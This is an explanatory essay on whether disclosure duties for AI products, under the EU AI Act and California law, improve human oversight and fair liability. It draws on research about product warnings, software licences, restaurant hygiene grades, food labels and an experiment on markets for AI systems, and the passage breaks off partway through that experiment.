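# Do warnings and disclosures to users improve human oversight and fair liability for AI products?

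## What must makers of AI products tell users, and what is that meant to achieve?

Companies that make AI products increasingly have to tell people, before or when they start using a system, what it can do, where it fails and how to supervise it. This upfront disclosure ranges from a one-line notice under a chat window to a long technical manual. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI systems sold or used in the EU, imposes several such duties, and California law imposes others. Legislators hope that people who know a system's weaknesses will catch more of its errors, and that blame will be assigned fairly when an error does hurt someone.

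### From the maker to the patient

Take an invented but ordinary product: software that marks suspicious nodules on chest CT scans, so that a radiologist looks at them again before writing a report. The company that develops the software and sells it under its own name is the provider, in the Act's vocabulary. The hospital that uses it is the deployer. The radiologist is the overseer, the person who has to monitor the system, check its outputs and step in when it errs. (People also call this person the human in the loop.)

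The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they fall under an EU product-safety law listed in Annex I and need an outside assessment before sale. Others are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, in fields such as education, asylum or criminal proceedings. The nodule software belongs to the first group. The law firm Taylor Wessing explained in 2026 that the vast majority of AI medical devices need an outside assessment under EU device law, which automatically makes them high-risk.

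The company must supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. For the nodule software, these would give the intended purpose (adults, chest CT, a second look after the radiologist's own) and the accuracy the company measured in testing. They would name any known circumstance that lowers accuracy, such as blurring when a patient breathes during the scan, and cover risks from foreseeable misuse, such as a tired radiologist treating an unmarked scan as clean. Where appropriate, the company adds results for particular groups of patients and specifications for the input scans. The instructions also cover human oversight measures, planned changes to the system, hardware, maintenance and, where relevant, how to read the logs.

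The Act's definitions, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), let a provider largely set its product's "intended purpose" through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Promises in a brochure count towards that purpose even if the manual doesn't make them. A provider that writes "adults only" excludes children from the intended purpose. But Article 13 also covers the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means uses outside the intended purpose that may result from ordinary human behaviour.

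Article 14 covers design as well as information. The company must build the software so that a person can oversee it effectively, and deliver it in a form that lets the radiologist understand its limits, interpret its marks, override them and stop the system safely. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers included only this one. They also see a mismatch, because the provider must enable awareness of a bias that arises in the deployer's workplace.

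Awareness is a fairly weak requirement, and the Act goes further in one field. When a deployer uses AI to identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. No comparable rule applies when a radiologist uses AI to read a scan. Police, migration and border authorities are exempt from the two-person check where it is disproportionate under the law.

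Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, the hospital must use the software according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system's performance and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and alert the company and the authorities. As an employer, it must also tell affected workers and their representatives before it introduces the system. Article 26 does not expressly require the hospital to give the radiologist the instructions. The hospital could meet its obligations with a training session and decide for itself how much of the company's instructions to pass on.

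A separate rule on AI literacy supports this less firmly than it used to. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced a duty to ensure sufficient AI literacy among staff with a duty to take measures that support it, and added that organisations do not have to guarantee a particular level of literacy in any individual. Article 26's stricter language about competent overseers therefore matters more.

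These disclosures may not reach the patient. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III. This requirement does not cover a device that is high-risk solely because of product law. Any duty to tell the patient about the nodule software would have to come from elsewhere, such as national rules on medical consent.

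### Notices to the public

Article 50, by contrast, covers many systems that are not high-risk, and it has applied since 2 August 2026. If our patient describes a cough to a chatbot on the hospital's website, the chatbot's provider must have designed it to tell the patient, from the start of the first interaction, that it is an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The patient may still never be told about the software that helped to read the scan.

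The same article obliges deployers to tell people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, to label deepfakes, and to label AI-written text on matters of public interest if no human has reviewed it. Providers of generative systems must add machine-readable marks to the output. Fines run up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the chatbot notice is meant to help people make informed decisions about the interaction and "calibrate their trust". That seems optimistic, because the notice doesn't include how often the chatbot is wrong or on which subjects, though it does let people who want a human ask for one.

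### When the high-risk duties begin

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems under product law, including the nodule software, Articles 13, 14 and 26 now apply from 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities that have to enforce the rules were not ready on time.

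Many products will still fall outside Article 13 in 2028. If the first unit of a system is on the market by the time the article takes effect, that model is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a company sells one copy of its software in July 2028, hospitals can keep buying the same model for years without Article 13 instructions. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives makers some reason to launch early and leave the design alone, which is an odd incentive in a safety law, although makers whose software needs frequent updates may not benefit for long.

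Two further changes could narrow the duties for medical devices. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, so that some AI Act provisions, including parts of Articles 9 to 15, need not also apply. Those articles include the rules on the provider's instructions and the design for oversight, but the hospital's own duties fall under Article 26 and would stand. Taylor Wessing also notes a pending revision of EU device law. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would make the device rules the main framework and leave the AI Act a limited role.

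### Kinds of disclosure

The word "disclosure" covers things that differ a good deal in what they give the reader. For the nodule software (all the wordings here are invented):

- A general warning is a standing notice that the system can err, with no indication of where or when. "Results may be inaccurate. Always apply clinical judgement."
- A specific disclosure names the tasks, inputs or conditions in which the system tends to fail. "The software misses more nodules on scans with visible breathing blur."
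- Instructions for use are the provider's document for the deployer. They may contain general warnings and specific disclosures, along with directions on how to operate and supervise the system.
- An AI notice tells people that they are dealing with an AI, or looking at something an AI made. It need not mention errors.
- A disclaimer is a contract term that tries to limit who can claim against whom. "The customer is solely responsible for all clinical decisions." It may sit in the same document as the warnings, but its job is to move losses, and a radiologist learns nothing from it about which scans to check.

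A confidence score next to a mark on a scan is a case-specific cue. The radiologist sees it when making the decision, but has to remember an upfront disclosure until then.

Article 13 clearly calls for specific disclosure. Article 14 is vaguer about automation bias. A provider could try to satisfy it with a sentence in the manual warning staff not to overtrust the software, but it is unclear from the text whether that would be enough.

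### The position in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to the AI Act. A product like the nodule software would come under the Food and Drug Administration's labelling rules for medical devices, and much of the rest is left to state law. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, counts disclosure among the four dominant American proposals for regulating AI, alongside registration, licensing and auditing, and argues that it depends on agencies with the expertise to verify what companies report. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which applies to the largest developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Before deploying a new model, they must publish a report describing its capabilities, intended uses, limitations and risk assessments. They must also report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or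 within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a critical commentary, traces the law to the theory that markets, shareholders and public pressure will discipline companies once the facts are public. It mainly objects that developers have to describe what they do without proving that it works. The reports are also mostly meant for the public and the state, and only indirectly for the person checking a particular output. An injured person cannot sue under the statute.

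### The two promises

Disclosure is meant, first, to improve oversight. A radiologist who knows that the software does badly on blurred scans can read those scans more carefully and save effort where the software is strong. Disclosure is also meant to make liability fairer, because a court can consider what each party knew when it made its choice. If the company disclosed the weakness and the hospital used the software on blurred scans anyway, the hospital knowingly took the risk. If the company knew about the weakness and didn't disclose it, the company should answer for the result.

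Disclosure is meant to give the hospital what the company knows about its software. The company has tested the software on a large set of scans with known answers, while a radiologist sees a fraction of that number and may learn of a missed cancer months later, if at all. Hospital staff cannot make up for that difference by being diligent. In Recital 72, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, legislators add that good information helps a deployer choose the right system. The hospital also has knowledge that the company lacks. In Recital 93, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, legislators describe deployers as best placed to understand how a system will be used in practice, and so to spot risks that the developer did not foresee.

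There is also a moral argument for disclosure, which holds even if disclosure doesn't help anyone catch more errors. People are entitled to choose their own risks, and they can't do that unless they know about them. A small hospital with one overworked radiologist might sensibly accept software that a large teaching hospital would turn down, and a regulator who set a single standard for both would take that decision away from them. The argument is strongest for whoever makes the decision, usually the hospital, and weaker for a radiologist who has to use what the hospital bought or a patient who never hears of it.

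Finally, some risk remains even after careful engineering. Designers generally prefer removing a hazard to warning about it, but no nodule detector finds every cancer. Making a detector more sensitive also makes it mark more harmless spots, so the company can trade one kind of error for the other but can't eliminate both. Article 14 reflects this by directing human oversight in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The provider can either tell people about those risks or leave them to find out for themselves.

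### How to judge whether it works

A warning improves oversight only if the human and the system together make fewer harmful errors. This is a stricter test than whether people read the warning, remember it or become more cautious.

Suppose that 100 patients in a batch of scans have cancer, and that the software marks 90 of them and misses 10. A radiologist who follows it every time also misses 10. This is overreliance: following a system's output when it is wrong. Now the hospital issues a warning and the radiologist becomes more sceptical. She finds 4 of the 10 cancers that the software missed, but she also dismisses 7 of its correct marks. Overreliance has gone down, and the number of missed cancers has gone up from 10 to 13. What the hospital wanted was appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. (The figures are made up.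 A full count would include false alarms as well, since a needless biopsy is also a harm, though usually a smaller one than a missed cancer.)

How useful a warning is also depends on the alternatives. It may work better than no warning but worse than a confidence score on each scan, or than software that rejects blurred images.

Liability rules need three separate tests, because a rule can pass one and fail the others. The tests are whether victims are compensated, whether blame falls on the people who could have changed the outcome, and whether those who can prevent harm at low cost have a reason to do so. Suppose the software misses a cancer on a blurred scan. The warning about blur was deep in a manual that the radiologist never received, and the hospital's insurer pays the patient in full. The patient is compensated, but if the hospital disciplines the radiologist, it blames someone who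 had no control over whether she received the warning. And if the company could have added an automatic check for blur at low cost, but does not have to contribute to the payment because of the warning, it has little financial reason to add one.

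## Do people read, understand and act on product warnings?

Lenders, surgeons and makers of solvents have had to inform or warn people for decades, and researchers have measured what people do with the information. Very few people read long disclosures. Short warnings on products work better than that suggests, at least when complying is easy.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have made the best-known case against requiring disclosures. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred that require one party to give another standard information. They then surveyed the empirical studies of such rules, in fields from consumer credit to surgery, and concluded that the technique regularly fails and can't be repaired. They object to lawmakers picking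 a package of information in advance and ordering a company to hand it over, but they don't deny that information can help people decide.

They argue that people avoid the information because it describes complicated facts in complicated language, and most people dislike both. Those who do read it often lack the background to use it, so the inexperience that justifies the disclosure also stops them from benefiting from it. For example, a patient who has never had to choose between surgery and radiation doesn't become a competent judge of the two by reading a consent form.

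There is also too much of it, both within each document and across all of them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the second difficulty the accumulation problem, and illustrate it in The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* with mortgages. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau redesigned its mortgage form, and the new version scored well in experiments. But a borrower signing a real mortgage receives at least 50 forms, which can easily exceed a hundred pages, and the Bureau's is only one of them. No single agency has the authority to shrink the stack. Each new rule uses up some of the borrower's attention, much as each herder's animals use up a common pasture, and lawmakers don't count the cumulative effect. (Their 2014 book includes an imagined day in the life of someone who reads every disclosure. As Bubb, in *TMI?*, retells it, the protagonist has to pause the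 morning news to catch the fine print in a commercial, and then breakfast is a slog.)

They propose dropping the mandates. If disclosure doesn't work, they say, nothing necessarily has to replace it, and people may even benefit from having less to read. They also think mandated disclosure displaces better regulation, because legislators can easily pass a disclosure law and move on.

### Six steps from a warning to a safe action

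Ben-Shahar and Schneider write that mandated disclosure needs "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements". The user's part of that series has about six steps. Suppose the manual for the nodule software includes a warning that the program misses more nodules on scans with visible breathing blur. The radiologist has to notice the warning, read it, understand it (including how much blur counts), and believe it rather than dismiss it as legal boilerplate. She then has to remember it weeks later when she sees a blurred scan, and act on it by reading that scan more slowly.

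In a hypothetical example, 1,000 radiologists receive the manual, and 70% of those who reach each step get through it. Then 700 notice the warning, 490 read it, 343 understand it, 240 believe it, 168 remember it and 118 act on it. The losses compound, so only about 12% (0.7 to the sixth power) act on the warning, even though 70% get through each step. Perfecting one step doesn't help much. If a brighter label got everyone to notice the warning, the final figure would rise only to 17%. Raising all six steps to 90% would bring it to 53%.

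In practice, the steps aren't independent. Visual Expert, a consultant's website, cites studies in which people were more likely to read a warning if they already thought the product was risky. So suppose instead that half of the radiologists are cautious and pass each step 95% of the time, while the other half are careless and pass each step 45% of the time. The average at the first step is still 70%, but about 74% of the cautious group and fewer than 1% of the careless group complete every step, or 37% overall. More people act safely than if the steps were independent, and nearly all of them were cautious to begin with. Some would have slowed down over a blurred scan without any warning, so counting everyone who behaves safely after a warning overstates its effect. A good study compares them with people who had no warning.

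People can also act safely without reading or understanding a warning. For example, a worker may put on goggles because everyone else in the room is wearing them.

### How many people read

The data on whether people read are unusually good, though they come from software licences, not safety warnings. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) used records of every web page that a panel of American households visited in January 2007. They counted how many potential customers of 66 software companies opened the licence, which the companies' sites made available but didn't force buyers to click through.

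Under the loosest definition of a shopping visit, shoppers opened the licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to companies that sold software, or about 0.05%. The median time on the licence page was 29 seconds, enough for an average adult to read perhaps 130 words, while the licences averaged 2,277. The share never rose above 0.17% under several stricter definitions, including one limited to people who had started to pay. The published version, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), covers 90 companies and also reports that one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence.

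Bakos and colleagues designed their study to test the "informed minority" defence of fine print. According to this argument, sellers can't easily tell which customers read the terms, so if enough customers read them and reject bad ones, sellers have to offer everyone good terms. Using a rough estimate of what good terms cost a software company, the researchers calculated that about 20% of shoppers would have to read the terms for this to work. The share they observed was around 200 times smaller. Companies may still behave well to protect their reputations, as the researchers acknowledge, but too few customers read the terms to force them to.

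*Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) found that making a licence more prominent had little effect on how many shoppers read it, and that those who did read it were equally likely to buy whatever its terms were.

The licence studies probably apply only partly to safety warnings. A licence is long and mostly concerns legal disputes that never happen, so ignoring it is often sensible, while a warning on a bottle of acid is short and can prevent an eye injury. The studies apply fairly well to long manuals. They also give some reason to doubt surveys that ask people whether they read. *Disclosure* (2019), a joint report by the Australian and Dutch financial regulators, ASIC and AFM, collected six studies in which people said whether they read product documents or privacy policies. Between 16% and 29% said that they did. These documents differ from licences, so the figures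 aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of two orders of magnitude suggests that many people report more reading than they do.

### Knowing a warning by heart

The same report shows how a regulator that measures only recall can overestimate a warning's effect. Dutch lenders must include the sentence "Caution! Borrowing money costs money" in advertisements for consumer credit. Within half a year, more than 80% of the population could recite it, and in 2009 the AFM declared it a success. In 2016, after testing behaviour, the regulator reported that the warning had no detectable effect on how often people clicked on loan banners, how they browsed or what they chose when they requested a quote. The tests covered only the short term, and ASIC and AFM don't rule out a slower benefit.

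Other warnings in the report failed at an earlier stage because many people did not understand them. Australian firms that give "general advice" must tell clients that the advice doesn't take their personal circumstances into account. Only 41% of participants in ASIC's research understood the limits of such advice, and 38% thought the adviser had a duty to consider their finances. Some saw the warning only as a way for companies to protect themselves.

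Borrowers interviewed about high-cost small loans mostly knew that the loans were expensive and had an idea of the alternatives, so more information couldn't have helped them much. They borrowed because they needed the money at once and had few other options.

Warnings can also make things worse. In experiments with simulated social media posts, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that when advertising tweets carried a risk warning, participants searched for less information, understood the risks less well and chose unsuitable products more often. Other research has found that some customers trust a salesperson more after hearing about a conflict of interest, because admitting it seems candid. Others become suspicious but take the advice anyway, to avoid appearing distrustful.

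The regulators chose these cases to show the limits of disclosure, and they say that findings about one product don't generalise to others. The cases therefore show that warnings can fail in many ways, but not how often they do. When it announced the report, ASIC (2019) said it was time to "call time" on disclosure as the default form of consumer protection, but neither regulator proposed abolishing it. They noted that journalists and competitors use disclosed information, and that consumers can consult the documents later if there is a dispute.

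### Where warnings did change behaviour

*Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior* (Cox et al., 1997) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 15 studies, each of which included a control group with no warning. On average, warnings increased safe behaviour among both students and non-students. This is evidence against the claim that disclosure never works, although a product label is much shorter than a mortgage file.

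A later, larger analysis, *Two Essays on Customer Protection Initiatives* (Purmehdi, 2016), combined 243 results from 66 papers with 33,243 participants. Purmehdi and three co-authors published the work as *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017). The analysis separated labels that explain how to use a product safely, such as "wear gloves", from labels that urge people to use less of it or stop, such as those on cigarettes. The table gives the average effect as a correlation, r, where 0 means no effect and, by convention, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.

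| Effect on | "Use it safely" labels | "Use less or stop" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Comprehension | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Recall | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Judgement | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Behaviour | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The two kinds of label do about equally well in every row except the last, where the correlations are 0.39 and 0.18. If two groups were the same size and half of all participants behaved safely, a correlation of 0.39 would mean that about 70% of one group and 30% of the other behaved safely. With a correlation of 0.18, the figures would be about 59% and 41%.

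Purmehdi offers some plausible reasons. A chemical burn is immediate, while cancer may come decades later. Someone who puts on gloves can still use the solvent, whereas a smoker who complies has to give up the product. An instruction to wear gloves also doesn't make people feel judged. Effort matters too. A sign on a broken door does very little unless there is another door a few feet away.

There are several reasons not to take 0.39 at face value. Many of the underlying results compare a better label with a worse one. When Purmehdi looked only at comparisons between a label and no label, the average effect across all outcomes was 0.24. His "behaviour" category also mixes real actions, such as putting on a mask, with softer measures, such as intentions to buy or to quit. Newer research on vaping has a similar limitation. UNC Hussman's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise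 quit intentions* reports a promising meta-analysis, but its outcomes are interest and intentions. Finally, results vary so much between studies that the effect on behaviour in any given case could plausibly be anywhere from clearly negative to very large.

The rows also don't cover the same people at all six steps, because different studies measured different outcomes. This may be why "use it safely" labels can have a larger effect on behaviour than on judgement. Alternatively, people may put on gloves lying next to the bottle without much changing their view of the danger, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

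A warning to read blurred scans more carefully has the form of a "use it safely" label, because the radiologist can follow it and still use the software. That is mildly encouraging. But missing a nodule doesn't physically hurt the radiologist, as acid hurts someone who handles it without gloves, and a second careful look takes time that a busy department may not have. The results for gloves and goggles are therefore probably near the upper end of what to expect.

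### Habituation and dilution

People, even diligent ones, respond less to a warning they have seen many times, an effect called habituation. According to *Why Warnings Fail* (*Occupational Health & Safety*, 2004), users learn that warnings are frequent and accidents are few. Suppose a solvent splashes someone once in every 2,000 uses. A worker who uses it 230 times a year will go almost nine years, on average, between splashes. On nearly all of those days she could skip her goggles without harm, so experience teaches her to ignore the label even though it is accurate.

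Dilution is a different problem, in which trivial warnings hide serious ones. Suppose a manual has 50 warnings, two of them about grave dangers, and a user reads only ten at random. Her chance of seeing both of the important ones is about 4%. If the company had printed only the ten most serious warnings, she would have seen both for the same effort. But the company has little reason to shorten the list. Purmehdi notes that manufacturers use labels partly to avoid lawsuits, and another warning costs almost nothing to print, even though it gives the user more to read.

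The evidence that warnings wear out with repetition is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. Researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority, whom ASIC and AFM cite, suggested "warning fatigue" as a possible cause of failure but didn't measure it. In Purmehdi's analysis, more frequent exposure had a small positive effect that wasn't statistically significant. The studies mostly tested very low or very high frequencies, so the frequency at which repetition starts to weaken a warning is unknown. Purmehdi also found no significant decline in the effectiveness of labels over the decades the studies cover. A particular warning can probably wear out for a particular user, but there is no good evidence that people have stopped responding to warnings altogether. Varying the message may help. The vaping researchers recommend rotating several warnings, mainly because vaping has more than one harm,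 and rotation should also slow habituation. Experiments on AI products would be needed to show whether the standing notices under chatbots wear out in the same way.

### Is disclosure worth having if few people read it?

Critics of Ben-Shahar and Schneider mostly accept that people don't read disclosures, but disagree with them about what follows. One reply, in the same series in The Regulatory Review, is that useless disclosure is a symptom of weak regulation. People faced with 30 prescription drug plans mainly dislike having to choose, which would be just as hard without the leaflets. The essay also discusses car dealers who let a buyer drive away before anyone has approved the loan, and later demand worse terms. Banning this practice would fix the problem, but a clearer form wouldn't. On this view, the law should stop companies from using disclosure to escape responsibilities they would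 otherwise have. Ben-Shahar and Schneider partly agree, since they too conclude that disclosure alone shouldn't have legal consequences.

This seems right about the car dealers, but it is a weaker answer to the risks that remain in any nodule detector, however well regulated.

Others blame poor design. Purmehdi's results give this some support. A more noticeable position on the product had a medium effect (0.32, from only nine results), and frightening pictures had more effect than eye-catching ones. Simplifying a document has had less consistent results. In one comparison that ASIC and AFM report, 41% of people chose a good insurance policy whether they saw a short fact sheet or the full document. The short sheet reduced the share who ended up with no insurance from 29% to 13%, but mostly by moving people to middling policies. In another comparison, 24% of people put a whole €10,000 investment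 into the best bond with a summary prospectus, and 34% did with a different short format. Design matters, but most people did not make the best choice even with the better format.

A third group falls back on the moral argument that people are entitled to choose their own risks. *Disclosure as Distribution*, a reply in the *Washington Law Review*, points out that on this view disclosure succeeds as soon as it happens, because it shows respect for people's autonomy. Calling it a failure assumes that only better decisions count. That is fair up to a point, but a regulator who relies on this argument can't also claim that the rule makes anyone safer. A disclosure also seems to show little respect for people who have no realistic chance of understanding it.

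The same article objects to treating a comparison of total costs and total benefits as decisive, because costs and benefits are separate things to count. They may also fall on different people. Suppose a notice about latex in gloves takes a million buyers a little time each to read and spares a few allergic ones a trip to hospital. Even if the total were negative, one could reasonably think that the million should put up with the notice.

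The evidence is mixed on who benefits from warnings and disclosures. Bakos and colleagues found that older and richer shoppers were more likely to open a licence, and according to the essay on weak regulation, better-off consumers use disclosed information to protect themselves while disadvantaged ones don't. But in an American experiment with advertisements for investment funds, a bluntly worded warning about past performance affected investors who knew little but not those who knew a lot, possibly because the knowledgeable investors were overconfident. The standard official disclaimer affected neither group. Long documents probably favour people who are already advantaged, and short, blunt warnings may do more for those who know least. The result for knowledgeable investors casts doubt on any rule that relies on warning experts.

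Disclosure might also work without users reading anything, because a company that has to publish an embarrassing fact may change its product first. *Disclosure as Distribution* credits the law professor Richard Craswell with the point that Ben-Shahar and Schneider systematically ignore such "dynamic" benefits. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that they overlook many cases in which mandates do seem to work, including restaurant and food labels, which are among the most studied.

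## Where has mandatory disclosure worked?

The best evidence for mandatory disclosure comes from restaurants and packaged food, where laws required sellers to show a short, standard label to people about to buy. One of the most famous results is now in serious doubt, but others have held up better, and some of the benefits reach customers who never look at the label. A 2026 experiment tested a similar label on AI systems.

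### The market for lemons

Economists often justify disclosure with an argument that George Akerlof made in 1970 about second-hand cars, the bad ones of which are called "lemons". Suppose (the figures are invented) that a good nodule detector is worth €100,000 a year to a hospital and a bad one €40,000, and that hospitals can't tell them apart. If half the detectors on sale are bad, a hospital will pay at most the average, €70,000. A company that spends €80,000 a year to make and support a good detector loses money on every sale, so it leaves the market. Only bad detectors are then left, and hospitals pay €40,000 for them, although they would have paid €90,000 for a good one.

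A label that reliably separated good products from bad would solve this, but voluntary disclosure often falls short of providing one. In theory, the law shouldn't need to require disclosure. The maker of the best product has every reason to publish its results, then so does the maker of the second best, and so on, until buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. But Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* that sellers disclose selectively, bury bad news or make the information complicated. A mandate with a fixed format gives them less room to do so.

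### How disclosure can help people who don't read it

Some buyers compare products on a simple score, and their choices put pressure on sellers. A letter grade in a restaurant window takes a second to read, so many more people use it than would use a long document. If a tenth of diners avoid a restaurant with a C, the owner may clean the kitchen, which benefits the other diners too.

Firms can also improve a product to avoid a bad label. Richard Craswell accused Ben-Shahar and Schneider of ignoring this kind of "dynamic" benefit.

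Finally, experts, journalists or insurers can read disclosures on behalf of everyone else. Ho argues in *Fudging the nudge* that detailed inspection data lets them check how well a food safety programme works and explain the results to consumers more persuasively. An insurer could similarly study the error rates of diagnostic software and charge hospitals that use a poor product more.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

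In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants post their inspection grades in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had already been visiting for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie reported that hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%. Revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the cards, but afterward a restaurant earned about 5% more with an A than with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. The drop in admissions mattered most, partly because it seemed to rule out the possibility that scores rose only because inspectors had become more generous.

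Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grading, according to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). Officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates the researchers identified.

Ho and his co-authors had assumed the finding was right. While designing a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions for foodborne illness vary so much that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they collected hospital records back to 1983 and salmonella reports back to 1964. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by a single egg ranch, had hit Southern California a few years before grading began. Illness in Los Angeles was already falling from that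 peak when the grade cards went up.

Salmonella rates fell about as much in Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, as in Los Angeles, which did. From 1994 to 1999, the rate fell from 24.8 to 11.0 cases per 100,000 people in Orange County and from 25.2 to 11.8 in Los Angeles. In 1998, the first year of the grade cards, the rate dropped by 41% in Orange County and by 20% in Los Angeles.

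Ho and colleagues also applied the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grading in 1998. None of them had changed its policy, but the model produced an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles. This was partly because the model used a single trend for foodborne illness and other digestive disorders in the comparison area, when one was falling and the other rising. With separate trends, admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 17% both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, and admissions for other digestive disorders rose by 8% or 9% in both, so essentially none of the change can be attributed to the grades.

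Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that they still find a clear decline when they compare Los Angeles with central and northern California, but they accept that it is not significant against the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and his co-authors had tested for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. The outbreak seems a much better explanation than spillovers, which also would not easily account for why Orange County improved more than Los Angeles in 1998 or why the decline started years earlier.

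The reanalysis doesn't challenge the other two findings. The revenue result is still good evidence that customers used the grades. But the fall in illness was the main evidence that higher inspection scores reflected cleaner kitchens. Without that evidence, it's hard to tell whether kitchens got cleaner or inspectors got more lenient. Leniency is a real possibility, since the website Transparency Policy reports some evidence that it grew, along with grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

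A later project in San Francisco, *Digitizing Disclosure*, put hygiene scores on the review site Yelp. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones, and by a further 9% when the site added an alert for the worst restaurants. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one. This suggests that both customers and owners respond to disclosure, but the project measured purchase intentions and inspection results, not illness.

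### Food labels

Researchers on food labels can separate two outcomes that are easily confused, namely what people choose and what firms make.

Evidence that disclosure changes people's choices is modest. Since April 2022, restaurants, cafés and takeaways in England with at least 250 employees have had to show calories on their menus. In *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling*, Kalbus, Adams and colleagues (2026) tracked purchases by a panel of about 7,500 people and used small outlets in Scotland and Wales as the comparison. They found no evidence of a change. Their best estimate was an immediate drop of 96 calories per person per week, from about 2,350, but the plausible range ran from 471 fewer to 280 more. The study therefore can't rule out a fairly large benefit, and it couldn't have detected a reduction as small as the 11 calories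 per meal suggested by the most recent pooled analysis. It also couldn't detect changes to menus, because the researchers had calorie figures from only one point in time and had to estimate them for 69% of products.

A broader review of 60 studies found more encouraging results for consumers, with labels cutting calorie intake by 6.6%. As FoodNavigator-USA's *Study* (2019) reported, the review also found that labelling reduced the trans fat in the products themselves by 64% and the sodium by 9%, but did not significantly change total calories or saturated fat. The trans fat figure comes from only three studies, but even the low end of its range is a reduction of more than a third. The sodium figure is less certain, since its range comes close to zero.

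Since 2016, Chile has required black octagonal warnings on the front of packaged foods that exceed limits on sugar, sodium, saturated fat or energy. In *Decreases in purchases of energy, sodium, sugar, and saturated fat*, Taillie, Bercholz and colleagues (2024) found that in the law's third year households bought 37% less sugar and 23% fewer calories from products over the limits than expected from earlier trends. The pattern was similar for richer and poorer households. People bought more of other products, so total calories purchased fell by less. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity* puts that overall fall at 8.3%.

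Not all of this can be credited to the octagons, because the same law also restricted marketing to children, banned sales of these foods in schools and later kept their advertisements off daytime television. The study had no untreated comparison group, and some results changed when the researchers used a shorter period before the law as the baseline. The 37% also reflects changes in recipes as well as in what people chose to buy. A yoghurt reformulated to fall below the limit leaves the "too much sugar" category even if the same people keep buying it.

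Companies did reformulate, though. The share of products over at least one limit fell from 51% to 44% after the warnings began, according to *Product reformulation in non-alcoholic beverages and foods*, which attributes such changes to firms trying to avoid warnings and the resulting loss of sales. A sharp limit gives firms a target, especially those just above it. From 2018, Chile's limit for sugar in solid food was 15 grams per 100. A company whose cereal had 16 grams could avoid a warning with a small change to the recipe, while a company at 35 grams had much less reason to try. If the first company made the change, even customers who never noticed the warnings would eat slightly less sugar.

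### A market with good and bad AI systems

Erlei and colleagues simulated a lemons market for AI. They recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 problems with two possible answers: ten skin images that might show cancer, ten loan applications and ten hotel reviews that might be fake. For each problem, participants could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. A correct answer earned 30 coins, whether it came from the participant or the AI, and participants found out immediately whether it was correct. The pool of systems changed after every problem, so participants couldn't find a good system and keep using it.

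Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. The researchers didn't tell participants how many. They also varied the information:

- With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names.
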